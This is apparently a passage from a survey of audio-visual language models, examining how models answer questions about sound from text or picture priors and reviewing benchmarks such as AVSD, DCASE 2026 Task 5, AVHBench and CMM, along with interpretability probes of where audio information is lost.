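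Another track of DSTC7, on written conversations from Reddit, had an extreme case of that last problem. Yoshino and colleagues report that a program that always replied "I don't know what you mean" had a BLEU-4 of 2.87 per cent when scored against five references, while the submitted systems scored between 1.01 and 1.83. The program got full marks on a question if just one of the five references was bland. When replies were scored against a single reference, almost all the systems beat it.

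One of the baseline paper's examples shows the effect on a grounded token. When asked the colour of a pillow, the full model answered correctly, but the other versions all answered "white", the most common colour for a pillow.

In Alamri and colleagues' ranking test, a model given only the question ranked the correct answer first among 100 candidates 20.0 per cent of the time. Adding the dialogue history raised this to 32.8 per cent, and adding the video as well raised it to 36.2 per cent. The model with the question and history was therefore right about nine-tenths as often as the one that also had the video. The choice of candidates probably helped it. Fifty of the wrong answers came from similar questions about other clips, but the other 49 were popular answers or answers to random questions, and a model can rule out many of those without the clip.

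The video improved the average position of the correct answer from 7.31 to 5.98 on questions with words such as "after" or "then", a much larger gain than on questions about sound.

A model given only text still gets some information about the clip. People who had watched the video wrote the earlier answers in the history, and in Alamri and colleagues' tests the history began with the script the actors had followed. The script by itself improved the average position by only 0.36, so most of the gain from the history came from the earlier questions and answers.

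Written captions made a larger difference in the DSTC challenges. In results that Yoon and colleagues list for two earlier systems, adding the caption raised the CIDEr of JSTL from 0.966 to 1.118 on DSTC7, and that of SCGA from 1.024 to 1.123 on DSTC8. *Video Dialog as Conversation about Objects Living in Space-Time* (2022) gave its COST system only the picture and the dialogue history, to avoid such shortcuts.

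These text-only baselines used small networks that learned language from AVSD itself. A current language model could probably guess more from the same text, so it is safer to treat the figures as lower limits.

### A penalty for copying

Yoon and colleagues developed THAM (Text Hallucination Mitigating) to train a model not to rely on the text, because they found that models' incorrect answers overlap with the input text more than the reference answers do. This evidence is weakened by how they identified incorrect answers. They counted any answer with a BLEU score below 0.1 against the reference as incorrect, but a correct answer in different words can also score that low.

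They attribute the copying to training. Many reference answers repeat words from the question or the history, so a model lowers its loss by copying, and it then copies even when the text doesn't contain the answer. In one example, the question is whether a man puts a towel and some clothes anywhere. A person would say that the clip doesn't settle this, but the model put together an answer from words in the text.

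THAM uses three language models:

- The main model receives the recording, the history, the question and the answer so far.
- The copying model receives the history and the answer so far, but not the question. It can't work out what the user wants to know, so its best strategy is to repeat likely phrases from the history.
- The grammar model receives only the answer so far.

Yoon and colleagues first train all three to predict the next word. They then train the main model again, with a penalty for any information that its internal features share with those of the copying model. Both models need grammar, so they subtract the grammar model's features from the copying model's first. In words, the new loss is

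$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + 0.01 \times \text{information shared by the main features and (copying features} - \text{grammar features)}$$

The shared information is the mutual information between the two sets of features. For long lists of numbers, nobody can calculate it directly, so a separate small network estimates it. This network receives real pairs of features, which come from the same example, and mixed pairs, which come from different examples, and learns to score the real pairs higher. The estimate is the average score of the real pairs minus the logarithm of the average exponentiated score of the mixed pairs. Training alternates between improving this estimator and changing the main model to lower the estimate.

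Apart from sampling error, the estimate cannot exceed the true value, but it can fall well below it. A low penalty may therefore mean that the main model has stopped sharing information with the copying model, or only that the estimator can no longer detect the shared information. The subtraction also assumes that two separately trained networks represent grammar in much the same way. It still helped in practice, because without it the penalty kept the cross-entropy loss from falling properly, as we would expect if the penalty was also penalizing grammar.

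Yoon and colleagues tested which inputs the copying model should have. The table gives the main model's CIDEr on the DSTC7 validation set, with a single reference for each question. (These figures aren't comparable with the test scores below, which use six.)

| What the copying model receives, besides the answer so far | CIDEr of the main model |
|---|---|
| History | 1.513 |
| Video and history | 1.482 |
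| Question | 1.329 |
| History and question | 1.306 |
| Video | 1.215 |

Including the question made the result much worse. Yoon and colleagues think this is because some AVSD answers are easy to infer from the question alone, so words taken from the question are often right. The question-only baseline's results are consistent with this. The version with video alone did worst, probably because its penalty pushed the main model away from features of the clip. The comparison doesn't include a model without a penalty, so it can't show whether the weaker versions helped slightly or did harm.

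THAM raised the CIDEr of its T5 model from 1.311 to 1.335 on DSTC7 and from 1.263 to 1.304 on DSTC8, averaged over five training runs. Adding the penalty to four earlier systems also raised CIDEr in all seven comparisons, by 0.016 to 0.056. This consistency is good evidence that the penalty improves AVSD scores, but the gains are small. The caption raised JSTL's CIDEr by 0.152, more than six times the T5 model's gain on the same test, DSTC7. Some of the penalty's gains may also come from better phrasing.

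Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the method failed on questions about sound. The vague answer about noise in the clip of the woman eating came from a model trained with the penalty. The failure isn't surprising, since the penalty discourages one use of the text but gives the model no more information about the sound.

In the follow-up, *HEAR*, several of the same researchers trained AVSD systems with and without sound. The scores hardly differed, and a few were slightly higher without sound. The systems scored noticeably lower on questions containing words such as "sound" or "speech" than on questions overall. The researchers called this fault the "deaf response".

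The remedy, HEAR, also takes an input away, this time in training. The simplest version sets the video features to zero whenever a question contains a keyword about sound. Some questions about sound contain no such keyword, so another version uses a classifier to estimate the probability r that a question is about sound. It then multiplies the sound features by r and the video features by 1 − r. With added training in reconstructing missing pieces of the sound track, HEAR reached a CIDEr of 1.376 on DSTC7, compared with 1.335 for THAM. However, this method can suppress useful video evidence. Whether two people are talking is a question about sound, but their moving lips may be the best evidence.

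### Answering questions about sound in silence

Audio language models, which take in sound and text but no picture, allow a more direct test. In *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, He, Du and colleagues (2025) asked five of these models multiple-choice questions about recordings, but replaced each recording with 30 seconds of silence. The questions came from three established tests: MMAU-test-mini and MMAR, which cover speech, music and other sounds, and MMSU, which covers spoken language.

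| Test | Questions | Guessing | Five models in silence, average | Qwen2.5-Omni in silence | Qwen2.5-Omni with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU-test-mini | 1,000 | 25.5% | 49.8% | 48.5% | 71.5% |
| MMAR | 1,000 | 29.3% | 36.6% | 32.4% | 56.7% |
| MMSU | 5,000 | 25.0% | 37.8% | 34.1% | 60.6% |

On MMAU-test-mini, the models got half the questions right without hearing anything. Some of those answers were lucky guesses. If we assume that a model either knows the answer from the text or guesses at random, the averages imply that it knew about 33 per cent of the answers on MMAU-test-mini, 10 per cent on MMAR and 17 per cent on MMSU. (The MMAR average may be slightly too high. The paper gives Kimi-Audio's score in silence as 46.5 per cent in one place and 40.5 in another, and the lower figure would bring the average down to 35.4.)

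With silence as input, the models' scores varied greatly by type of question, which a single average for the whole test hides. On MMSU, they averaged 44.7 per cent on questions that require reasoning and 31.2 per cent on questions about what is audible. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 26.0 per cent on the second type, close to guessing. These lower scores are somewhat reassuring about tests of perception, the type closest to asking for a grounded word in a dialogue.

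### Sorting questions by whether they need the sound

He, Du and colleagues also used the silent test to sort training data. Their dataset, AudioMCQ, has 571,118 multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote mainly from existing descriptions of recordings. Three audio models answered every question with silent audio. Questions that at least two models got right went into the "weak audio contribution" group, and the rest went into the "strong" group.

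The weak group contained 54.8 per cent of the questions and the strong group 45.2 per cent, even though the language model had been told to write questions that nobody could answer without listening. Such an instruction evidently doesn't ensure that the questions depend on the recording.

Chance explains only part of the 54.8 per cent result. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two will be right 15.6 per cent of the time, so that share of questions would fall into the weak group even if every question required listening.

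The share of weak questions also varied by source. It was 75.5 per cent for questions based on CompA-R, a dataset about reasoning, but only 26.7 per cent for those based on TACOS, which deals with when sounds occur. The order and timing of sounds are hard to guess. Similarly, in AVSD, questions about the order of events gained most from the video.

He, Du and colleagues then had a language model examine the weak questions, and it judged that 31.1 per cent could be answered from their wording. They attribute the other 68.9 per cent to general knowledge acquired in training, although these must also include the lucky guesses.

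Qwen2.5-Omni was trained in two stages to test whether the sorting helps in training. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, and the second was reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Training | MMAU-test-mini | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 71.0 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Mixed questions, then mixed | 74.2 | 74.4 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
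| Weak questions, then strong | 78.2 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 69.3 |
| Mixed questions, then strong | 76.4 | 75.1 | 67.0 | 71.7 |

The second and fourth rows make the most useful comparison because they share a first stage and differ mainly in the questions used for reinforcement learning. The model trained on strong questions scored higher on every test, by 0.7 to 2.5 points. The 2.5-point gain on MMSU is the most convincing because it amounts to 125 questions, compared with 21 for the 2.1-point gain on MMAR. He, Du and colleagues also scored the models on just the strong questions within each test. On those, reinforcement learning with mixed questions helped little and sometimes lowered the scores on MMAR and MMSU, while training with strong questions improved them. This supports the idea that a model learns little about listening from questions it can answer from text.

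The third row is less encouraging. The best scores on both versions of MMAU came from a model whose first stage used only weak questions. He, Du and colleagues explain that about half of MMAU-test-mini is weak too, so the training resembled the test. On a test like that, practice at answering without the sound can pay off. (They also chose when to stop training by scores on reordered copies of the MMAU-test-mini questions, which may favour that column slightly.)

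### A competition on questions that need listening

DCASE, a yearly series of challenges in sound recognition, made the same idea into a public competition in 2026. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5*, describe how the organisers filtered the four-option questions:

- They discarded a question if more than one of a group of audio models answered it correctly in silence.
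- They discarded it if the correct option had the lowest perplexity of the four in silence.
- They discarded it if a text-only model could answer it from common knowledge.
- People then listened to the recording and checked that the marked answer was right and the other three were plausible but wrong.

The final test had 3,000 questions, and 14 teams entered 36 systems. The best system, which combined MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking with Qwen3-Omni, got 58.3 per cent right. The median was 50.9 per cent, and guessing would get about 25.5 per cent. DCASE's official ranking lists Qwen3-Omni without further training at 53.2 per cent, although He, Sun and colleagues write that the organisers ran such baselines only on the development set, which has 1,607 questions and is easier.

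The perplexity filter removes the questions on which the text favours the right option, so on many of the remaining questions the text favours a wrong one. This puts a model that follows its language prior at a disadvantage it wouldn't have in most conversations. These scores therefore don't measure the models' error rate in ordinary use.

The filters worked well but not perfectly. Nam (2026), in *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors*, tested Qwen3-Omni on the development set and found that its accuracy fell from 65.9 per cent with the recording to 30.9 per cent without it. On a sample of the official training questions, it fell only from 89.3 to 57.2 per cent. Entrants were therefore preparing for a listening test with questions that could often be answered without the recording.

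The explanations that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for the answers to the training questions had a related fault. Tathe (2026), in *DCASE 2026 Audio-Dependent Question Answering Task*, found that 68.5 per cent of these explanations didn't address every answer option, and argues that the explanations taught models to answer from text.

Nam tried a stricter rule for selecting questions than He, Du and colleagues had used. A question qualified only if Qwen3-Omni answered it correctly with the right recording and incorrectly both with no sound and with the sound of another clip. Only 4,738 of 19,480 training questions qualified. Nam trained the model on these and on 237 examples without sound, for which the correct response was that the audio didn't settle the question.

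Accuracy on the development set rose from 65.90 to 66.02 per cent, a gain of two questions. A text-only program that matched badly formatted replies to the options raised it to 67.27 per cent. Before this matching step, two repeats with different random seeds reached only 64.16 and 65.21 per cent, both below the untrained model. The repeats don't support Nam's description of the gains as consistent, though modest.

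The trained model corrected 130 errors and made 108 new ones, so the net gain of 22 understates how much its answers changed. It improved on questions where the text was misleading and got worse on questions that the text could answer. We would expect this if the model relied less on text without getting much better at interpreting the audio.

The result seems to conflict with He, Du and colleagues' gains from strong questions. One difference is that Nam's rule kept only questions the model already answered correctly, so training on them may have taught it little. But adding 1,312 questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions lowered accuracy to about 61 per cent. Nam had suspected that such questions might require abilities the model didn't have. Reinforcement learning after the first training didn't help either.

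Results from other teams also suggest that training on listening questions mattered less than the choice of model. One team used MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking without further training, asked each question with the options in five orders, and took a majority vote. It scored 57.0 per cent, 1.3 points behind the winner. When the team trained the model, accuracy on the development set fell from 67.7 to 59.0 per cent. The winning team sorted its training questions by comparing answers with and without sound, but it also used separate sound-recognition programs and combined several models' answers, and no experiment isolates the effect of the sorting.

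All 36 systems missed the same 233 questions. He, Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the underlying models share weaknesses, and call for better audio encoders and more pretraining on sound. If the systems had guessed independently, we would expect all 36 to miss fewer than one question in 3,000. However, the teams built them on only six base models, and six independent guesses would all be wrong 18 per cent of the time. The 233 questions could therefore be ones where the models get nothing useful from the audio, or ones where the text leads them all to the same wrong option. Because some guesses are right by chance, the fact that at least one system solved each of the other 2,767 questions is weak evidence that current models can get the answers from the audio.

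### What silence can't settle

A model that has always received sound may behave oddly when there is none, and Nam's figures for the development set contain a sign of this. Qwen3-Omni answered 657 questions correctly with the right recording and incorrectly with no sound, a result usually taken to mean that the questions need the recording. With the sound of an unrelated clip, it still answered 283 of them correctly, which is 43 per cent and well above the rate for guessing. Some of its errors without sound were apparently due more to the absence of any sound track than to the absence of the right one.

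A model that answers correctly without sound may still use the sound when it has it. On the sample of training questions, Qwen3-Omni was right 57.2 per cent of the time with no sound but only 45.7 per cent with a random clip. So on at least 11.5 per cent of the questions, it answered correctly from the text alone but wrongly with the random clip, which shows that it was using the sound even when it didn't need to.

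He, Du and colleagues' definition of audio contribution blurs this distinction. A question scores 1 if the model is right only with the sound, −1 if it is right only in silence, and 0 otherwise. They interpret 0 as meaning that the model gives the same answer both times. But a question also scores 0 if the model answers "violin" with the sound and "flute" in silence and both are wrong, even though the sound changed the answer. If the model is right both times, the sound may still have raised its confidence from 0.4 to 0.99, which only a comparison of probabilities would reveal.

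Multiple-choice questions also make the task easier than dialogue. If "siren" is one of four options, the model doesn't have to come up with the word, and ruling out two options from the text raises the chance of a correct guess to one half. He, Sun and colleagues suggest open-ended questions, but these need a grader that doesn't favor answers just because the text makes them plausible. The silent tests also use audio-only recordings, so they can't show whether an omni model would use a clip's sound or infer it from the picture.

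## Tests in which picture and sound disagree

In most videos, picture and sound agree, so a model can describe the sound correctly without using the audio. Suppose the dog barks in nine of every ten clips that show a dog. A model that reports barking whenever it detects a dog is right 90 per cent of the time. On a test with equal numbers of barking and silent dogs, it would be right 50 per cent of the time. Researchers can build such a test by searching for clips in which a visible object makes no sound. They can also make mismatched clips by replacing a video's soundtrack with one from another video.

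An early count used ordinary clips. Nishimura, Nakada and Kondo (2024), in *On the Audio Hallucinations in Large Audio-Video Language Models*, asked Video-LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, "What do you hear?" about 1,000 videos. They read every answer and found hallucinations in 332 of them. (One part of the paper gives 323.) They sorted the errors into three types:

- Both the object and the action were wrong.
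- The object was right but the action was wrong, as when the model reported a woman playing a harp and the woman was doing something else.
- The action was right but the object was wrong, as when it reported a trumpet and the instrument was a tuba.

The most common type of error was getting the action right but the object wrong. Many of these errors involved musical instruments, and the model often replaced a rare one with a piano, a violin or a drum.

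Nishimura and colleagues blame the model's reliance on the picture, but their count doesn't test this. In one of their examples, the model reported a crying baby although no baby was in view. Writing "violin" for a rarer instrument could also come from the language prior or from mishearing.

The sound tracks appear to have contained the missing information. A small classifier trained on top of MS-CLAP, a network that compares sound with text and never receives the picture, caught 90.6 per cent of the hallucinated sentences. Of the sentences it flagged, 85.4 per cent were hallucinated. Some of this success may come from the classifier learning which words, such as "trumpet", are often wrong.

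### Silent objects and unseen sources

Later tests ask about either the picture or the sound while the other suggests a wrong answer. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) used 2,136 clips, 1,030 of them mismatched. GPT-4 used existing captions and a list of visible objects to sort each clip's contents into things both visible and audible, things visible but silent, and things audible but out of view. People corrected the results, and a program inserted them into question templates.

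| What the question tests | Sample question | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sound wrongly inferred from the picture | "Is the dog making sound in the audio?" | 2,290 |
| Picture wrongly inferred from the sound | "Is the dog visible in the video?" | 1,136 |
| Matching | "Are the context of video and audio matching?" | 1,876 |

The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions of each kind. AVHBench also has 1,106 reference captions for testing free descriptions.

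*The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) introduced CMM, a benchmark of 1,200 recordings with two questions each, one about something present and one about something absent. The recordings form six groups of 200, three of which test whether a model relies too much on the picture, the sound or the language prior. In one clip, a man plans a woodworking project with a hammer in view, but the sound track has only his voice and birdsong. The question is "Did you hear hammer hitting in the audio?" Another clip has thunder but no visible lightning. In the language prior group, a video shows shoes on someone's fingers, and the question is whether there are shoes on feet.

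The other three groups test pairings that are common in training data. For example, a model might be given a recording of a whimpering dog and asked whether the dog barks.

Scoring has to allow for models that answer "yes" to nearly everything. Leng and colleagues therefore report perception accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right when the correct answer is "yes", and hallucination resistance, the share it gets right when the correct answer is "no". Kim and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 can be misleading here because a model that almost always answers "yes" can score higher than a more accurate one. Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to practically every AVHBench question and had an accuracy of 50 per cent and an F1 of 67. Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026), in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, tested video-SALMONN 2 on the questions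 about sound and found a higher accuracy, 63.2 per cent, but an F1 of only 54.0.

### How much of the error comes from the picture

A model that wrongly reports a sound may have inferred it from the picture, or it may tend to say "yes". Kim and colleagues also asked the AVHBench questions about sound with the picture removed. The false-report rates below, derived from their published figures, show how often a model said that a silent object was making a sound.

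| Model | With picture and sound | With sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69% | 64% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 38% | 17% |

Gemini would have made most of these errors without the picture. For VideoLLaMA2, adding the picture more than doubled the rate of false reports. It also raised the rate of correct "yes" answers from 76 to 87 per cent, so accuracy fell only from 79.8 to 74.2 per cent. The picture gave the model both useful and misleading hints about the sound.

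CMM provides more evidence that this error can occur without a picture. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a hallucination resistance of 34.0 per cent when the picture suggested a sound, but only 14.5 per cent on recordings without a picture.

Still, the picture does cause some errors. When Leng and colleagues gradually blurred the hammer clip, the model became less likely to say that it heard hammering, though this was a single example. In *Separate First, Fuse Later* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-Omni answered 74.3 per cent of the AVHBench questions about sound correctly. When the researchers forced it to treat the sound as the main evidence, without any training, its accuracy rose to 79.4 per cent. So for some of the questions, the model had the necessary information from the sound, but the picture overrode it.

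### Which direction of error is more common

Li and colleagues published the newest AVHBench scores by direction in May 2026. Chung, Kim and colleagues published others in *MAD* in January 2026. The table gives the accuracy of models without extra training, next to an older Gemini result.

| Model | Tested by | Questions about sound | Questions about the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Kim and colleagues | 63.0% | 83.3% |
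| Gemini 3 Flash | Li and colleagues | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | Li and colleagues | 77.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | Li and colleagues | 74.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Li and colleagues | 61.4% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Chung and colleagues | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | Chung and colleagues | 75.7% | 79.0% |
| VideoLLaMA2.1 | Li and colleagues | 73.9% | 61.7% |

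On the matching questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.8 per cent and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking 70.7 per cent.

In six of the eight rows, the model did worse on sound. CMM scores show the same pattern. In Chung and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was right 64.5 per cent of the time when the picture was misleading and 72.3 per cent when the sound was. VideoLLaMA2 scored 71.8 and 80.0 per cent. In April, Baid and colleagues reported 73.3 per cent for VideoLLaMA2 when the picture was misleading, the average of its scores for perception accuracy (82.0) and hallucination resistance (64.5). So, with some exceptions, models wrongly infer sound from the picture more often than they wrongly infer the picture from sound.

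The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact scores. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has two AVHBench scores for sound that differ by nearly 12 points, which is more than most of the differences between models.

A higher error rate on sound also doesn't prove that the picture is the stronger influence, because a model may be worse at processing sound than pictures. In Kim and colleagues' tests of VideoLLaMA2, adding the sound raised false reports of unseen objects from 11 to 28 per cent. That increase is nearly as large as the picture's effect on false reports of sounds.

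Baid and colleagues reach a different conclusion with the same model family. Giving the model more video frames lowered its accuracy on sound from 76.8 to 74.0 per cent, but adding the sound raised its accuracy on the picture from 61.5 to 77.2 per cent. In Kim and colleagues' tests, adding the sound lowered accuracy on the picture from 80.7 to 75.2 per cent. The two studies' results are 2 points apart when the model has both inputs and 19 points apart when it has only the picture. Unless differences between model versions explain the larger gap, the way researchers remove the sound probably matters a lot, as it did in the tests with silence.

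### Speech that doesn't fit the picture

AVHBench mostly concerns sounds such as barking and engines. *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can relate the content of speech to the picture, using 2,405 questions made from narrated cooking videos. In some clips the speech comes from another video, and in others the cook describes a step that happens earlier or later. The table gives accuracy on the six tasks.

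| What the model has to decide | Guessing | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the speech describes what the video shows | 50.0% | 55.1% | 93.1% |
| Whether an object is visible | 50.0% | 79.5% | 86.1% |
| Whether an event is visible, such as a certain action on a certain object | 50.0% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Whether the event happens while the cook describes it | 50.0% | 51.1% | 85.2% |
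| Whether the event is in the past, present or future | 33.3% | 30.6% | 53.9% |
| Which action is on screen while the cook describes another | 33.3% | 61.8% | 69.3% |

Qwen3-Omni answered that the speech described the picture in every clip where this was true, and in about 90 per cent of the clips where it was false. Poor speech recognition can't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues had the model transcribe the speech, its transcripts differed from those of Whisper, a speech recognition program, by only about 9 per cent of words. It also identified fairly accurately when the speech occurred. Adding a written transcript to the question didn't help the model judge whether the speech matched the picture (53.3 per cent). The model had both pieces of information but failed to compare them.

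The speech also made the model report things that weren't on screen. Removing the sound raised accuracy from 79.5 to 84.9 per cent on objects and from 74.3 to 87.1 per cent on events.

The questions about events, however, are weak evidence about what a model sees, because the narration or the wording of the questions must often reveal the answer. Qwen3-Omni answered 80.3 per cent of these questions correctly without the picture, more than with picture and sound together. Zhang and colleagues describe this result as a drop, but their figures show a rise.

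### Errors without any conflict

Models also make many errors when there is no sound to mislead them. *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Zha and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniVCHall, which tests video alone. It has 9,027 questions about 823 clips, about half real and half AI-generated. The questions cover objects, scenes, events, actions, relations, attributes, timing and camera movement, either separately or in combination.

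About 27 per cent of the multiple-choice questions include an option such as "None of the above" or "All are correct". A model cannot answer these questions by elimination and has to check each choice against the picture. Accuracy dropped considerably on them, though some of the drop may come from a bias against choosing "None of the above" rather than from poor vision.

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the 39 models, at 77 per cent. GPT-5.2 and the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 76 per cent, while people scored 95 per cent. Camera movement was the hardest category, because models can mistake a zoom for a moving object. Scores also fell when questions combined several types of detail. Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B correctly answered 61 per cent of the multiple-choice questions about one type, but 53 per cent of those about several. These errors come from misperceiving the picture or from the language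 prior, and a better balance between picture and sound wouldn't correct them.

### From yes-or-no questions to ordinary answers

Yes-or-no questions, like multiple-choice questions, give the model the word. A model might say "yes" when asked about barking but never mention barking in a free description. It might also correctly answer "no" when asked about barking and then write that a dog growls. The questions reveal a bias towards reporting expected things, but they can't show which word of an ordinary answer will be wrong.

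Baid and colleagues used a test closer to ordinary answers. They gave models both sound and picture but asked them to describe only one, using 400 clips and 400 mismatched versions of them. In one mismatched clip, frogs were on screen while a woman spoke and a cat meowed, and VideoLLaMA2 described croaking. Across the clips, its CIDEr score for sound descriptions fell from 27.9 to 13.1 when the sound track was replaced, while its score for picture descriptions hardly changed, from 28.5 to 29.7.

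This is good evidence that its descriptions of sound depended partly on the picture, though the size of the fall is uncertain. The replacement sounds have different reference captions, which may be harder to match. A model wrote the references, and people checked only a tenth of them, finding 95 per cent of those accurate.

Clips edited so that picture and sound disagree can contain combinations that are rare in real recordings, such as footsteps out of time with the picture or an indoor echo over a field. A model could fail on these clips because they are unlike its training data, even if it handles a home video of a visible but silent dog well. In AVHBench, the correct answer to the matching question is always "no" for an edited clip and "yes" for an unedited one, so a model could also succeed by detecting the edit. CMM avoids this in its tests of picture against sound by using real clips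 in which the two happen to differ.

It can also be reasonable for a model to trust the clearer source. If nine in ten visible dogs bark, the odds of barking are 9 to 1 before the model uses the sound. Suppose its sound features are blurred, and the features it receives are four times as likely for a silent dog as for a barking one. The odds become

$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{4} = 2.25$$

which is a probability of 69 per cent, so "yes" is the better guess. In a test where half the dogs are silent, the same features give odds of 1 to 4, and "yes" is usually wrong. A model that guesses well on ordinary videos can therefore do badly on AVHBench. If the features were 100 times as likely for a silent dog, "no" would be the better answer in both settings.

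This defence works only for sounds that a model recognises poorly. It doesn't apply to Qwen3-Omni's errors on the cooking videos, where the model recognised most of the words. The questions are also about what is audible, so a guess from the picture doesn't help the user if the model presents it as something in the audio.

### Larger and newer models

In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, with 30 billion parameters, scored about 13 points higher on sound and 12 points higher on the picture than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, so the gap between the two scores narrowed only from 8.6 to 7.7 points. The gap was 5.2 points for Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers. The gap appears to shrink from 20 points to almost zero between the two Gemini models in the table, but more than half of that change comes from a lower score on the picture, and different researchers ran the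 tests.

Models that process only video provide clearer evidence on the effect of size. Leng and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA-OneVision with language models of 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. When the video contradicted common sense, hallucination resistance rose from 55.0 per cent with the smaller model to 75.5 per cent with the larger. For objects and events that are common in training data, it rose only from 91.5 to 93.5 per cent. On OmniVCHall, Qwen3-VL-Instruct improved from 63 per cent with 2 billion parameters to 74 per cent with 235 billion, and 7 of those 11 points were gained by 8 billion. InternVL3.5 improved by only one point between 4 and 30 billion. The largest models still score far below people.

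The closed models in these tests are no longer the newest, so current ones may do better. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which He and colleagues tested on spoken questions, is newer than Gemini 3 Flash. But a newer model isn't always better at comparing picture and sound. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 77.7 per cent on judging whether speech describes the video, 23 points above its larger successor, which answered "yes" far more often.

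## Where sight and sound are lost inside the model

When a model reports barking but the sound track is of typing, its audio encoder may have lost the typing, or the typing may have reached the language model, which then answered from the picture. Researchers can tell these cases apart by looking inside the model. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) did this mainly with Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a smaller version of a model from the tests above.

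The researchers used 500 clips from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube videos with human-written captions of their sounds. Half the clips kept their own sound tracks. For the other half, they compared captions of the pictures with captions of the sounds to give each video a sound track that fitted it badly. In one mismatched clip, a black bird sits on a wire with its beak open while a man talks and water runs.

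The instruction was to "describe what you see and hear". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compared each description with the reference captions and gave separate scores from 0 to 1 for picture and sound. It deducted points for invented sounds as well as missing ones. Two graduate students scored 200 of the descriptions in the same way, and their rankings agreed fairly well with Qwen3-32B's, with a correlation of 0.82 for sound and 0.73 for picture, where 1 is perfect. The students read the captions without watching the clips, so they couldn't have caught an error in the references.

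Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60 per cent for sound on the matched clips and 23 per cent on the mismatched ones.

### How much attention the sound receives

In each layer of a transformer, every position in the sequence gathers information from itself and the positions before it. The layer calculates a weight, called attention, for each of these positions, and the weights add up to 1. Selvakumar and colleagues averaged the attention from the words of the description to the video, the audio and the instruction.

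The audio received 40 to 50 per cent of the attention in layers 0 to 5 and almost none after that. The video's share rose in the middle of the model and reached 20 to 40 per cent in layers 15 to 30. The instruction received the most attention throughout, although it had the fewest tokens.

Attention is an unreliable guide to influence, so these figures do not show that the sound stops mattering after layer 5. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) found a sharp rise in attention to the video at layer 31 of the same model, which has 36 layers. Most of this attention went to a few tokens, usually the first of a frame. These were attention sinks, positions that attract attention because a few of the numbers in their vectors are extremely large, not because they hold useful information. The researchers then blocked all attention from text to video and audio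 from layer 31 onwards. Accuracy on AV-SpeakerBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos, barely changed, going from 42.24 to 42.52 per cent, so these answers did not depend on the late attention.

### Reading words from internal states

After the last layer, the model multiplies its internal vector by a fixed matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers to find which word each vector is closest to producing. Selvakumar and colleagues used it at the positions that hold the sound and recorded the top word at each.

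Many of these words named sounds or their sources, such as "drill", "engine", "horse" and "keyboard", and some were in Chinese. They appeared mostly in the last five layers. Sources appeared more consistently than actions such as "drilling", and descriptions such as "light music" were rare.

The judge then checked how many sounds in the reference captions these words covered. The table compares the results with the written captions' scores on mismatched clips.

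| Model | Sounds found in internal states | Caption score for sound |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 61.4% | 23% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 75.4% | 22.1% |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9% | 34.1% |

The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the two columns measure different things. The internal score measures recall, so wrong words don't lower it. But a caption that mentions both the typing and a dog that isn't in the recording loses points for the dog. The lens also produces a word for every sound position in every layer, so it has many chances to produce the right one.

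Individual clips are stronger evidence. In some, the caption left out the correct sound, yet the word for it appeared in the model's internal states. On a mismatched clip, the picture couldn't have supplied that word, so the information must have come from the sound track. The encoder may also have picked up the other 39 per cent of sounds, because the lens can only find information that the model stores in roughly the form it uses for output words.

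### Blocking attention to the picture

Information can be present in a model without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Selvakumar and colleagues used attention knockout, which sets chosen attention weights to zero. They blocked attention from the words of the description to either the video or the audio, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. If the description changed, the blocked path had been influencing it. They also asked the model to describe only what was visible or only what was audible, rather than both at once.

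| Clips | Description of | Effect of blocking the audio | Effect of blocking the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | picture | no significant change | about 10% lower |
| Matched | sound | about 10% lower | about 10% lower |
| Mismatched | picture | no change | about 40% lower |
| Mismatched | sound | up to 50% lower | large improvement |

On the matched clips, scores for descriptions of sound fell by only about a tenth when the audio was blocked. The researchers conclude that the model was inferring much of the sound from the picture. The drop may also have been small partly because each test blocked the audio in only nine of the model's layers.

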